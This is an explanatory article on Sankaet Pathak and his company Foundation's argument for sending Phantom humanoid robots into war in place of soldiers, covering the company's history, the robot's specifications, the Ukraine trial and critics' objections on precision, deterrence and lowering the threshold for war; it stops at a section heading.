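# Sankaet Pathak's case for sending humanoid robots to war in place of soldiers

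## Pathak, his company and its robot, 2024 to 2026

Sankaet Pathak runs Foundation Future Industries, a robotics company in San Francisco. He argues that humanoid robots should do the most dangerous work of war in place of soldiers, starting with going first into a building when nobody knows who is inside. He also says these robots would kill fewer civilians than bombs do, and that an army with enough of them would deter attack. He made all three claims in Koetsier's *Terminator?*, a podcast interview from Thanksgiving 2025.

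A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs so that it can use stairs, doors and tools made for people. Armies already use many robots, but nearly all fly, roll or walk on four legs. Foundation's humanoid is called Phantom. The company describes its business as "dual-use", meaning that it sells to both civilian and military customers.

### From Synapse to Foundation

Pathak trained as an electrical engineer and wanted to start a hardware company, but investors would only back software, he said in an early-2025 interview with the research firm Sacra, Asplund's *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*. So in 2014 he co-founded Synapse, whose software connected finance apps with the banks that held their customers' money. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. The banks held $60 million to $90 million less than Synapse's records showed, according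 to the US consumer finance regulator's summary of the case, CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. Many customers lost savings. Pathak mostly blames Evolve, a partner bank, which denies much of his account. Schwartz and Garfinkle's *The spectacular Synapse collapse* (2025) reported both versions and noted that a federal criminal investigation was under way. Synapse later agreed to a court judgment with a one-dollar penalty, which let the regulator draw on a compensation fund. Customers are to receive $46 million, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*.

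Foundation started the same spring, in April according to a June 2024 CNBC report carried by NECN, or in May according to the timeline in the company's *Culture*. Pathak had two co-founders. Arjun Sethi ran the investment firm Tribe Capital, which led Foundation's first funding round of $11 million. Mike LeBlanc had spent 14 years in the Marine Corps and had co-founded Cobalt Robotics, a maker of autonomous security guards.

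Within weeks, the new company was in trouble over its fundraising document. In it, Foundation claimed that General Motors had committed to invest, had opened its factories for data collection and would be the first customer, with a target order of $300 million. General Motors told CNBC that it had never had an agreement of any kind with Foundation. LeBlanc confirmed this and said he was embarrassed that the material existed. Pathak did not respond to CNBC's questions. Many of the figures about Phantom come only from the company, and this episode is a reason to treat them with caution.

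Pathak credits acquisitions for how quickly Foundation developed its robot. He told Koetsier that the company bought an AI research lab in Munich and a hardware firm that made good actuators, the motor and gearbox units that move a robot's joints. Foundation also hired engineers from Tesla, Boston Dynamics and SpaceX. According to its timeline, the team had a wheeled Phantom in December 2024 and a legged one taking its first steps in March 2025.

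### Phantom MK-1

The first-generation robot, Phantom MK-1, is roughly the size of a man, at about 1.75 metres tall and 80 kilograms. Its stated payload is 20 kilograms, but Pathak told Koetsier that the company understates this number and that the robot can carry more than 40. It walks at 1.7 metres per second, a brisk human pace, and navigates with eight cameras instead of the laser scanners common on other robots. Foundation charges about $150,000 for one, or $100,000 a year on lease, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*.

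Pathak talks about the actuators more than any other part of the design. If a person pushes against a moving Phantom arm, the joint gives way and turns backwards. An ordinary industrial joint needs an extra sensor to detect the obstruction before it can do the same. Phantom's gearboxes also have very little friction. Pathak puts their efficiency above 95%, against 40 to 45% for industrial ones, which means less heat, less wear and longer running. But a joint with so little friction is hard to stop at an exact point, so the robot has to correct its aim by camera. The fingers on the first hands open and close together and cannot spread or move one at a time, but that is enough to lift a car part. Pathak said in late 2025 that a more human hand, with tendons running from motors in the forearm, was in development.

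Two layers of software turn an order into movement. A language model takes a request, even a vague one such as "Bring me something healthy to eat", and breaks it into steps, such as finding the apple, picking it up and putting it on the table. A second model, which Pathak calls an action model, works out how the hand must move to carry out each step. He told Asplund that companies could adapt the first layer from freely available models but could not buy a good version of the second, so Foundation spent most of its effort there. The action model lacks data because nobody has a large stock of recordings of robots doing physical work indoors. Pathak planned to gather that data by putting robots into dull factory jobs that people keep quitting. He guessed that collecting enough for a general model would take about a decade, but in the same conversation he expected millions of humanoids to be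 at work within five years. Both can be true if the early millions do narrow, repetitive jobs, which are very different from clearing an unknown building.

### Who controls the robot

Until the software is good enough, people have to handle what it can't by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot's movements from a distance. Pathak favours teleoperation as a backup. The robot works by itself, a human takes over when the model makes a mistake, and the engineers use the recording of the takeover to improve the model. He thinks a company that relies on teleoperation alone cannot grow because, as he told Asplund, a robot working three shifts a day needs three operators, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators.

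Who decides when an armed robot uses force is a separate question. Discussions of military robots sort the answers by the human's position relative to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. Suppose a robot comes through a doorway and its cameras pick up a figure holding what may be a rifle.

- With a human *in* the loop, the robot may flag the figure as a target but cannot fire until a person approves that particular shot.
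- With a human *on* the loop, the robot fires by itself, and a person who is watching can stop it if there is time.
- With the human *out* of the loop, the robot selects the target and fires, and nobody supervises the decision.

The term "autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human approval once someone has activated it. The second and third arrangements fit this definition.

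Pathak's argument depends on a distinction that is easy to miss, between teleoperating a robot and approving its use of force. He told Koetsier that Foundation's military robots would work like present-day drones, "autonomous on how, but not on what". The robot would control its own movements, while a person would decide where it goes and what it shoots. Foundation's stated policy likewise reserves lethal decisions for human operators. The Next Web sees a tension between that policy and the company's aim of reducing teleoperation over time. The two are compatible in principle, since a robot that climbs stairs unaided can still wait for permission to fire. But the concern is reasonable in practice, because Pathak's own arithmetic gives a company reason to want each person to supervise many robots, and a person will give each request to fire less attention as the number of robots grows.

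### Why he turned to the military

Pathak first wanted to work with armed forces because he hoped to build a city on Mars, a reason that had little to do with sparing soldiers. He told Koetsier that he could not build one without learning to build, maintain and defend infrastructure. In the earlier conversation with Asplund, he said he had at first wanted to do only defence work, because the military seemed the best place to teach robots how to build cities on another planet. But the Pentagon's first requests were for maintenance and logistics, which factories also need, so the company "decided to broaden our aperture and be dual-use".

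The early record only partly supports this story. Two months after its founding, Foundation told investors in a fundraising document quoted by CNBC that its robots would take over work in "factories, warehouses and eventually homes". Pathak also told Asplund that he and a co-founder toured many factories before starting the company, and that car bumpers and cramped production lines persuaded them that a robot needed two hands and two legs. Perhaps he had both civilian and military markets in mind from the beginning and pitched each to the audience most likely to pay for it.

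Home robots became a lower priority for Pathak. He believes that falling birth rates will leave too few people to do physical work and could bring down industrial civilisation, and he thinks the world has about thirty years to automate. Given that deadline, he said, a consumer robot "might distract us". He was more interested in robots that could build houses and cars than in ones that could fold laundry. By late 2025 he had told Koetsier that the right machine for a home was probably not a humanoid.

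Foundation's published *Master Plan* sets out this thinking at length, in six steps: build the most capable humanoid robots; sell enough of them to bring in more than $1 billion a year; get whole fleets to coordinate their work; use the profits to build a base in Antarctica; develop whatever else such bases require; and build on the Moon and Mars. Bringing in $1 billion a year would take about 10,000 robots leased at $100,000 a year each. The company calls the third step "fleet coherence", meaning that every robot keeps track of what the others are doing. Pathak gives the example of a Martian city that needs one hospital. Once some robots have finished it, the rest should not start on another.

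The plan gives two reasons for defence work: settlements need guarding as well as building, and rivals of the United States are developing military robots, so the country and its allies must keep up. For these reasons, the company declines to join most American humanoid makers in promising not to arm their robots.

The first reason is weak support for robot soldiers. When Koetsier asked what a city on Mars would need defending against, Pathak replied that there would be an American city and a Chinese one. He then said his real interest was in how the Department of Defense builds and maintains large installations in remote places. That is a good reason to have robots lay airstrips and refuel aircraft, but not to send them into combat in place of marines. Pathak did try to connect the two in November 2025, when he told Newsweek that robots could learn skills for the Moon through military tasks,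 including breaching barriers in combat zones. But the case for fighting robots rests on the danger to soldiers and on rivalry with China and Russia, and he described his co-founders LeBlanc (a former marine) and Sethi (the "ex-Pentagon person") as more passionate about those subjects. By April 2026 he was making the patriotic argument himself. "You cannot build a utopia and then not defend it," he said of the United States in Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*.

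### What the company stands to gain

Foundation makes money if governments accept Pathak's argument, and it presents the Pentagon as an existing customer, citing a figure of $24 million. Fox Business reported this as a single contract to test robots that would breach enemy sites, and Semafor as a deal that the company had recently signed. But the money comes from several research contracts with the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. Some of these contracts came with Foundation's purchase of another company, Boardwalk, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million, as The Next Web reported in its other article. NBC Bay Area found at least $18 million in federal contracting data, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches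 Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration*. The contracts are therefore real and near the advertised size, but they pay for research, and the Pentagon has not ordered a fleet.

The company's best-known backer is Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, who invested in it and later became its chief strategy adviser. He told Fox Business that he invested because the United States had to beat China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the contracts "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". A Foundation spokesperson told CNBC that Trump had been an investor before he was an adviser and that he and the company shared a vision of bringing manufacturing back to the country. The spokesperson did not address whether Trump's name had helped the company win any award. Warren has not produced evidence that it did, and the contracts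 inherited from Boardwalk are poor examples for her charge. The wider dispute also covers other companies in which the president's sons have invested or taken roles. Democrats on the House oversight committee estimate that such companies have received more than $725 million in federal loans, grants and awards during his second term, according to Gizmodo's *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*.

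Investors have so far mattered more to Foundation than the Pentagon has. In spring 2026 the company had raised about $21 million in total and was seeking $500 million at a valuation above $3 billion. That gives it a strong reason to say that a large military market is near.

By the end of 2026 Foundation was short of cash. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* (2026) reported in November that the company had missed payroll after Pathak borrowed $4.6 million to buy a house in California. Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November, and LeBlanc sued him and the company the following week. According to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026), the complaint alleges that the $4.6 million was company money, that Pathak approved the loan in August 2025 while he was the only board member, and that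 he fired LeBlanc for raising the matter. The complaint also says Pathak justified the dismissal by accusing LeBlanc of "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud". Faisal's *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on any of these claims. Separately, the South Korean manufacturer Baro Studio is suing Foundation for $1.25 million over parts for a production run of 100 robots.

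## The first full statement of the case, October to December 2025

Pathak made his case for robot soldiers in several interviews in late 2025, while Foundation was seeking Pentagon contracts. In October he told a television reporter that he wanted humanoids to be a "first line of defense", according to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*. In early November he showed Phantom to Newsweek in New York. Miller (2025) reported in *Ultimate Warrior?* that the company was discussing with the Department of War how robots might help with or take over soldiers' most dangerous tasks. Pathak made the case most fully in the Thanksgiving podcast with Koetsier, who followed it with a column for Forbes in December.

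In *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, his summary of the column, Koetsier quotes Pathak as saying that "you should really work hard" to give the US military smarter tools. In the podcast, Pathak introduced those words as his co-founders' opinion. He then made the same point himself, adding that the tools should be cheaper and more precise.

### Sending a robot in first

Pathak wants robots to take over both dull and dangerous military work. His example of dull work is inspecting drones. He told Koetsier that the armed forces struggle to hire people for it, and he thinks a short-staffed logistics organisation puts soldiers at risk. The dangerous work is being the "first body" into a place when nobody knows what is there. Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) gives the example of entering a cave or a building to search for enemy fighters. Pathak told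 NewsNation that within ten years humanoids would enter active battlefields first, and soldiers would follow only if necessary.

Koetsier remarked that most of this was moving, checking and building things, and not pulling a trigger. Pathak answered that at some point the robots probably would pull the trigger. If the robot is "docile", he said, the enemy will not come out of hiding, so "you have to be first body in and deadly". (A machine transcribed the podcast, so the exact words are uncertain. Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, quotes the line as "first body and deadly".)

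The reasoning is about ambushes. Soldiers entering a building need to find out where the defenders are. A defender who sees an unarmed robot can stay behind his wall, let it walk past and save his ammunition to ambush the soldiers following it. If the robot can kill him, he has to shoot at it, run or surrender, and any of these shows where he is.

This is a fair argument against relying on a harmless robot, but a weaker one for arming it. An unarmed robot with cameras can still map the rooms and find anyone who has hidden badly. An armed robot gives the defender a reason to hide better as well as a reason to shoot, and his choice will depend on whether he thinks he can beat it. Pathak said Foundation was then setting up its first pilot of building breaches.

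A larger difficulty is that saving soldiers is an argument for robots of any shape. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a Ukrainian ground vehicle, costing between $10,000 and $30,000, that held a position in place of infantry. Ground robots handle roughly 80% of Ukraine's front-line logistics, including carrying explosives forward and the wounded back. These robots already keep soldiers out of danger without legs, although their battery life and ammunition are limited and their operators need more training than one might expect.

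So Pathak needs a separate reason for the human shape. In June 2026 he told Corbyn, for the BBC report *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?*, that the world is built for people and a humanoid can use existing tools and weapons. This argument is most convincing indoors, where a robot may have to climb stairs and open doors. But Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, a firm that advises on humanoid robots, told Corbyn that today's commercial humanoids can barely handle warehouse packing, "let alone open a door", and that four-legged robots cross ground faster and more efficiently. Outdoors, the human shape can look pointless. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that Scott Patterson, a former marine who runs a laundry robotics company, watched a video of Phantom loading mortar shells and said that an automatic turret would do the job.

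Phantom was also far from able to go in first. The MK-1 that Corbyn saw had no battery and no protection from water or dust, and it could not get up after a fall. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, told her that in a real entry the robot might have to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and immediately find its way around unfamiliar rooms. Focal News reported that in July 2026 an MK-1 tried for 15 minutes to load mortar shells and failed.

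Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same outlet that the technology was "a decade or even more" behind what the market expected. That is close to Pathak's own guesses of about ten years, both for humanoids to lead the way onto battlefields and for Foundation to collect the data they need. The two men disagree more about whether it makes sense to plan for tens of thousands of robots before one can clear a building than about when that might happen.

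### Choosing one person in a building

Pathak's second claim is that humanoids would spare civilians. He told Koetsier that military robots had mostly been aircraft, which he called "a very crude instrument". He said that an army that wants one person in a building and will not risk its soldiers can only destroy the building, whereas a humanoid could go in after that person and leave the others alone. He has repeated this often. In September 2026 Tangermann quoted him as saying that a humanoid could walk in and "go directly to the target". He told Knight, a reporter for Wired, that he did not think he could end wars but thought he could help make them more precise.

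Armies can also use small drones. In Ukraine, these have flown through windows to kill particular people, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), which republishes a report by TIME magazine. A humanoid therefore has to do better than both a bomb and a small drone. It might do so behind closed doors, or when someone wants to surrender, which nobody can do to a bomb. The same report describes three bloodied Russian soldiers who came out of a building in January 2026 and surrendered to an armed ground robot. Their surrender is good evidence that a robot on the ground can end a fight with less killing, although this robot was a kind of small tank, not a humanoid.

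Precision also depends on recognising people. The laws of war require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. This is hard in a dark room, where a fighter may have no uniform and a civilian may be holding something that looks like a gun.

Griffin gave Corbyn two examples of how AI can fail at this: some soldiers easily fooled AI systems by turning somersaults, and others by putting cardboard boxes over their heads. A system that has learned what people look like when they stand and walk may not recognise a rolling body or a moving box as a person. Griffin still thinks humanoids in the military could reduce the risk to soldiers. Foundation bought one of his institute's spin-out companies for its technology.

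In both examples the AI missed soldiers. This shows that a fighter could get past a robot and endanger the troops coming in behind it. It does not show that a robot would shoot a civilian, but the same weakness could cause that mistake too, since frightened civilians also behave in unusual ways. The TIME report gives the hypothetical example of a child running towards a robot with open scissors. A person would see at once that the child was hardly a threat, but nobody knows whether a robot would.

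In 2025 Pathak's answer was that a human would choose the targets. A person watching through the robot's cameras, rather than the software, would then have to tell enemies from civilians. That person sees less than a soldier in the doorway would, but can wait another second to be sure without being killed. Even Sháněl (2026), a critic of robot soldiers, accepts in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier* that human soldiers panic and mistake civilians for enemies.

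The advantage lasts only as long as the army is willing to lose the robot. An operator ordered to protect a $150,000 machine has a reason to shoot early, so the precision argument depends on cheap robots. It also fits badly with a plan to arm the robot so heavily that defenders fear it, because a defender who expects to die if he shows himself may not risk coming out to surrender.

Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* reported in spring 2026 that Foundation planned to move to front-line deployments away from civilians. This is a sensible way to avoid early mistakes, but it would not test the claim, because a humanoid would spare the most lives in a building full of families, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

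Even a robot that worked perfectly might not reduce total civilian deaths. Suppose bombing a building kills ten bystanders and sending in a robot kills two. If commanders attack more than five times as many buildings because they have no soldiers to lose, more bystanders will die overall.

### A hundred thousand robots as a deterrent

Koetsier asked whether China would win any future conflict if it could build more humanoids than the United States. Pathak replied that the result might instead be like mutually assured destruction, in which "nobody wins and everybody pacifies themselves". He said the biggest effect of nuclear weapons had been to limit the force that countries use, which is why the United States and Russia do not fight each other directly. He thought ordinary military power could create "a similar disincentive". If the US military had 100,000 robots and could show that they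 worked, he said, it would "end a lot of wars before they start".

Mutually assured destruction describes two countries that can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Some of their weapons, such as missiles on submarines at sea, would survive the attack and could be fired back. A simple comparison shows why this discourages war. Let *p* be the attacker's chance of winning, *G* the value of what it would gain, *q* the chance of retaliation and *L* the loss that retaliation would cause. On average, an attack pays only if

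*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*

Nuclear weapons raise *L* to most of a country's cities and the people in them, so even a small chance of retaliation outweighs anything the attacker could win.

If two robot armies fight each other, the direct loss is machines. At Pathak's long-term figure of $20,000 each, losing all 100,000 would cost $2 billion. A government that badly wanted some of its neighbour's territory might consider that a low price. Robots therefore do not deter war the way nuclear weapons do, which is by threatening unbearable losses.

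Robots could still deter by lowering *p*, because a country that expects its invasion to fail has little reason to start one. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and they call the nuclear kind deterrence by punishment. Ordinary armies have always deterred by denial, and a large force of working robots would presumably add to the effect.

But deterrence by denial is much less stable. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike stays safe even if its rival doubles its arsenal. A force of 100,000 robots might deter a rival only until the rival has 200,000 or finds a way to jam or hack the original force. Each government also has to guess who would win a battle between such forces, and a war can start because both expect to win. A race to build more robots may not favour the United States. Pathak told NewsNation that the United States and China were "neck to neck" in research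 but that the United States lagged in manufacturing capacity. Months earlier, he had told Asplund that some Chinese companies had already shipped more than a thousand humanoids.

The comparison works better when only one side has robots. The other side would be risking its soldiers and, after a defeat, occupation, which could well deter it from attacking. But the destruction would no longer be mutual, because the country with the robots would have much less to fear from starting a war itself.

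Pathak also conceded that nuclear weapons had moved much of the fighting into proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides in another country. If robots worked like nuclear weapons, they might do the same.

### Whether robots make war easier to start

Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, told TIME that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war". Sháněl explains that coffins coming home remind the public how many lives a war takes, so a government that can promise fewer deaths faces less political backlash for using force. It may then use force sooner, keep fighting longer or take on missions it would once have refused.

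Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, made a similar objection, telling Corbyn that lethal autonomous weapons lower the barrier to war, dehumanise it and make it harder to say who is responsible. She is most concerned with machines that choose their own targets. Kavanagh's objection is broader because it depends only on the soldiers being somewhere safe, so it applies even if a person approves every shot.

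The absence of people could also make a small clash grow. The TIME report gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a crewed American warship through it, or sinking that ship, would be a grave step. Doing the same with an uncrewed submarine feels less provocative. Each government might therefore take steps it would otherwise avoid, and the two could end up in a full war.

Pathak answered that "peace through strength is a thing". He told Koetsier he wished humans were not built that way, but said that unless their biology changes, the way to avoid being bullied is to make the bully expect a beating.

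Pathak is talking about how an enemy would respond to American robots, whereas Kavanagh is talking about what a country would do with robots of its own. Both could be right, because the robots might make other countries less likely to attack the United States and also make the United States more likely to attack them. Pathak did not discuss that possibility with Koetsier, but it is hard for him to avoid because it follows from his first argument. The more soldiers the robots save, the less the fear of losing soldiers will restrain a government.

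No army has many humanoid robots, so neither side's argument has been tested directly. Kavanagh's objection at least rests on the familiar observation that democratic governments worry about casualties. To answer it, Pathak would need to explain what else would restrain a country that could fight without casualties.

### Prices and production targets

At Foundation's lease price of $100,000 per robot per year, the 100,000 robots in Pathak's deterrence argument would cost $10 billion a year. That is about 1% of what the United States spends on defence, so the price alone would not rule out the idea.

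He expects robots to become much cheaper. He told TIME that each would probably cost less than $20,000 "once we get to half a million". At $20,000 each, a force of 100,000 would cost $2 billion, if Foundation sold them at cost. But half a million is five times the number the deterrent force needs, so whoever bought the first 100,000 would pay more. At 40,000 robots a year, the rate Pathak was aiming for, the company would need twelve and a half years to build half a million.

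Ukraine's ground vehicles already cost about what Pathak hopes a Phantom will cost one day. At the prices given in Small Wars Journal, $2 billion would now buy about 67,000 to 200,000 of these vehicles.

Another of Pathak's arguments about cost weakens the case for his robot. He complained to Koetsier that the United States was spending $100,000 for every $1,000 its opponents spent, as when an army fires an expensive missile at a cheap drone. If a $1,000 drone destroys a $150,000 Phantom, the ratio is even worse, at 150 to 1. It would still be 20 to 1 if the Phantom cost $20,000. The robot would be worth sending only if it did something valuable before a drone found it, such as taking the place of a soldier who would have died.

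The force of 100,000 robots would also need 300,000 remote operators at Pathak's ratio of three per robot, one for each shift. If the robots moved by themselves and one person could supervise ten, the number would fall to 30,000. The cheaper deterrent, with 30,000 people, therefore depends on software that Foundation has yet to perfect.

Production has fallen furthest behind the plan. In the podcast, Koetsier listed Foundation's targets as 100 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027. Pathak called this "exceptionally hard" but thought the company had "a decent shot" at the 2026 figure. He planned to build a couple of hundred robots in the first quarter and perhaps a thousand in the second, then speed up to about 5,000 a quarter. He expected to finish 2025 with more than 40. At the time, two were doing real work, both in a car factory and plugged into the mains. News coverage added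 the targets together, as in *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027* (Alleyne, 2025).

By spring 2026 Pathak was telling Semafor that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year", which put off mass production until 2027. In September he said that Foundation had rolled out around ten robots, some of them with the Air Force, according to Tangermann. The company may have built more than it had placed with users, but ten is a thousandth of the year's target. The shortfall hurts the deterrence argument most, because only a large, proven force could persuade a government to call off an invasion, while even a single good robot could save the soldier who would otherwise go through the door first.

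Foundation presented the second-generation Phantom in November 2026, and Pathak said that a simpler design had halved the cost of its materials and parts. Initial production is due to begin in early 2027, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). Pathak had told Corbyn in June that the goal was to be making at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, which would leave the company less than a year to reach that rate after building its first few.

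## The Ukraine trial and the "moral imperative", February to June 2026

In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine, which the company called the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat zone. Pathak had until then argued mostly from what his robots might do in the future, but he could now cite a test. By April both he and LeBlanc had spoken of a "moral imperative" to put robots on the front line.

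### What the robots did in Ukraine

The trial was a closed demonstration at an undisclosed location, according to Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*. The US government backed it and Ukrainian officials took part, according to Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, which cites CNBC. LeBlanc went with the robots. Pathak said that during the visit you could hear bombs go off, and that the electricity cut out.

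He described a modest job in which a robot picked up supplies outdoors and carried them indoors, so that no soldier had to step out into enemy fire. This mattered because the troops LeBlanc saw in Ukraine were dug into strong positions, but drones could attack them whenever they went outside, and a soldier could die fetching water.

Pathak told Business Insider that the test covered only this "supply pickup", but other accounts describe more. According to Levytska's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (2026), TIME reported in March that Foundation had initially sent the robots to support front-line reconnaissance. The BBC reported in June that testing in Ukraine had included weaponisation (fitting a robot with a weapon or training it to fire one). According to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, Pathak told Euronews in July that testing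 had covered both carrying supplies and mapping the insides of buildings.

Some of these accounts are compatible. TIME gave the purpose of the trip, which may have changed on arrival, and CNBC described the tests as still going on in May, so the mapping could have come later. The weaponisation report is harder to reconcile with the rest, because Pathak told Euronews a month later that he expected to start testing weapons options "as early as next year". The robots may have handled weapons as cargo, since Semafor described them in the spring as able to inspect and transport weapons. Pathak's account of the February test is the most believable, because a company that hopes to sell fighting robots has little reason to play down what they did.

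The public evidence on the trial is thin. TIME and Business Insider quote only Foundation's founders about it, and neither gives the number of trips or failures, the distance covered, or how often a person took over the controls. Pathak said that the company had heard of "significant interest", which is not an order, and that he did not want to "overstate" the pilot. The Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi concluded in *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* that the machine had potential but was still far from a "super soldier".

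LeBlanc came home more convinced than before. He told TIME that he had seen "a complete robot war", with machines doing most of the fighting and people supporting them, the reverse of his own time in Afghanistan. But the machines he saw at work were drones and ground vehicles. Their use is good evidence that robots can take over much of a war, but it doesn't do much to show whether those robots need to be humanoid.

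### One phrase, two arguments

LeBlanc used the phrase first, saying in TIME's cover story, *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), that there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". Other outlets soon repeated the line, including Futurism in *Colonel Roboto*. In April Pathak told Business Insider that there was a "moral imperative" to put humanoids on the front lines rather than in people's kitchens. He called the industry's interest in home robots "kind of stupid", because people can make their own coffee and fold their own laundry.

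LeBlanc compared a robot with the soldier it would replace, so the duty he described falls on whoever gives the orders. Pathak's duty falls on engineers and investors, because he compared two uses for the same robot. His argument is easier to dispute, since a robot that could reliably make coffee, a trivial task for a healthy adult, might let a disabled person live alone. The argument was also new for Pathak, who in early 2025 had avoided the home market because it might distract the company from automating industry.

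LeBlanc's version is the one that bears on robot soldiers, and it works roughly like this:

1. Soldiers die fetching supplies, scouting and entering buildings.
2. A robot could do these jobs.
3. If a robot can do a dangerous job, it is wrong to send a person.
4. So it is wrong to send soldiers to do them.

Few people would dispute that soldiers die this way. *'Robots don't bleed'*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, reports that RUSI land warfare expert Robert Tollast told CNN that drones watching from above had made movement near the front "almost deadly". An unnamed roboticist who knows Foundation told Knight that soldiers still die at "that first entry through a door". He pointed to Fallujah in Iraq, where several thousand insurgents hid among 10,000 buildings and American troops searched door to door.

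The moral rule in the third step is also attractive, but it needs two conditions. The robot must do the job about as well as a person would, because if it breaks down halfway with the water, a soldier still has to go out, and now the enemy is watching the spot. It must also not put other people in greater danger. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, told TIME that a person who falls over next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and asked whether a humanoid would. An enemy could also hijack a whole fleet through a hidden flaw in its software, according to the same article, as republished by The Independent (Uganda).

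These conditions are fairly easy to meet when the job is carrying water, but much harder when it is killing. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called killing by robots "a question of human dignity", on the grounds that machines will never understand the ethical implications of what they do. He is thinking of the person being shot at, whom LeBlanc's argument leaves out. LeBlanc could reply that a human who approves each shot supplies the understanding the robot lacks, but that would answer Asaro only while a human really does approve each shot.

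LeBlanc also argues that robots could benefit the people facing them. Soldiers under stress sometimes commit war crimes, and he thinks a machine without fear or fatigue would show more restraint. It could also keep working amid radiation, chemicals or germs that would kill a person. But its restraint would help civilians only if it could tell them from fighters.

### Whether Phantom could do the job

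Even at its lowest stated payload, 20 kilograms, the MK-1 could carry a useful load of water to soldiers pinned down in a bunker. But it has no waterproofing and too little battery life for long deployments, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*, and the one the BBC saw in June had no battery at all. Ukraine is often muddy, and the robot would probably have nowhere to recharge in a bunker.

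The robot also falls over. During TIME's visit to the company's headquarters in February, a Phantom collapsed more than once, and the founders did not flinch, which suggests that they were used to it. A humanoid has about 20 motors, and a small fault in one can make the robot useless. If each motor has a 99% chance of getting through a mission, faults are independent and the robot needs all 20, its chance of finishing is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. Nearly one mission in five would fail. A four-wheeled vehicle has fewer joints that can fail, and it stays upright when it stands still.

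Hands are the other weak point. Pathak told Business Insider that the big engineering problem was building a hand that was dexterous and reliable but not too heavy, expensive or hard to manufacture. Opening an unfamiliar door, changing a magazine or pulling a trigger takes much better hands than carrying a box. In February the company let TIME photograph a Phantom with a shotgun, a revolver, a pistol and a replica M-16, but holding a gun for a photograph is far easier than using one in a fight.

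Robert Griffin has reason to want the robot to succeed, because he was a technical adviser to Boardwalk, the company that Foundation bought. But he told Knight that it was hard to separate what humanoids can do now from what they might do later, and that building "an actual human soldier" raised problems in every part of robotics.

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, was more pessimistic. He expects it to take more than a decade for humanoids to work reliably in complicated, unfamiliar places. A combat robot would first have to cope with many kinds of ground, rubble on stairs and blocked doors in the laboratory. He said that getting from a solid laboratory demonstration to a first deployment "is always at least 10 years". Brooks is a long-standing sceptic, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot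 vacuum maker iRobot*, reported that he had called Elon Musk's plans for humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". His "always" may prove too strong, given how fast the AI that trains these machines is improving, but better AI does not solve hardware problems such as waterproofing motors and making batteries last through the night.

Some experts disagree with him. The unnamed roboticist thought robots for first entry were so close to feasible that he was surprised they weren't already in use. Colby Adcock, who runs the military AI company Scout AI, told TIME that humanoids were "probably a couple years out" from combat. Adcock is not a neutral judge, because he also sits on the board of Figure AI, a humanoid company his brother founded.

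The disagreement is partly about which job the robots would do. Phantom's work in Ukraine was close to carrying a box ten metres along a path it had walked before. Foundation also planned to work with a Marine Corps course on "methods of entry", training the robots to fix explosives to doors. That is harder, but somebody can rehearse it on a known kind of door and steer the robot from cover. Brooks's objections apply in full to searching the rooms behind the door. The moral argument therefore has some force for supply runs, but almost none yet for the fighting LeBlanc wants robots to do.

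Foundation says its second-generation robot, Phantom MK-2, fixes several of these faults. Pathak told Euronews that it is waterproof and dustproof, carries about 80 kilograms and can survive falls with impacts of nearly 100 g, compared with 12 to 15 g for the MK-1. He had told CNBC that it would carry twice as much as the MK-1, or about 40 kilograms. The company says the battery holds three kilowatt-hours, enough for three hours if the robot uses one kilowatt on average.

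### Why the robot should look like a person

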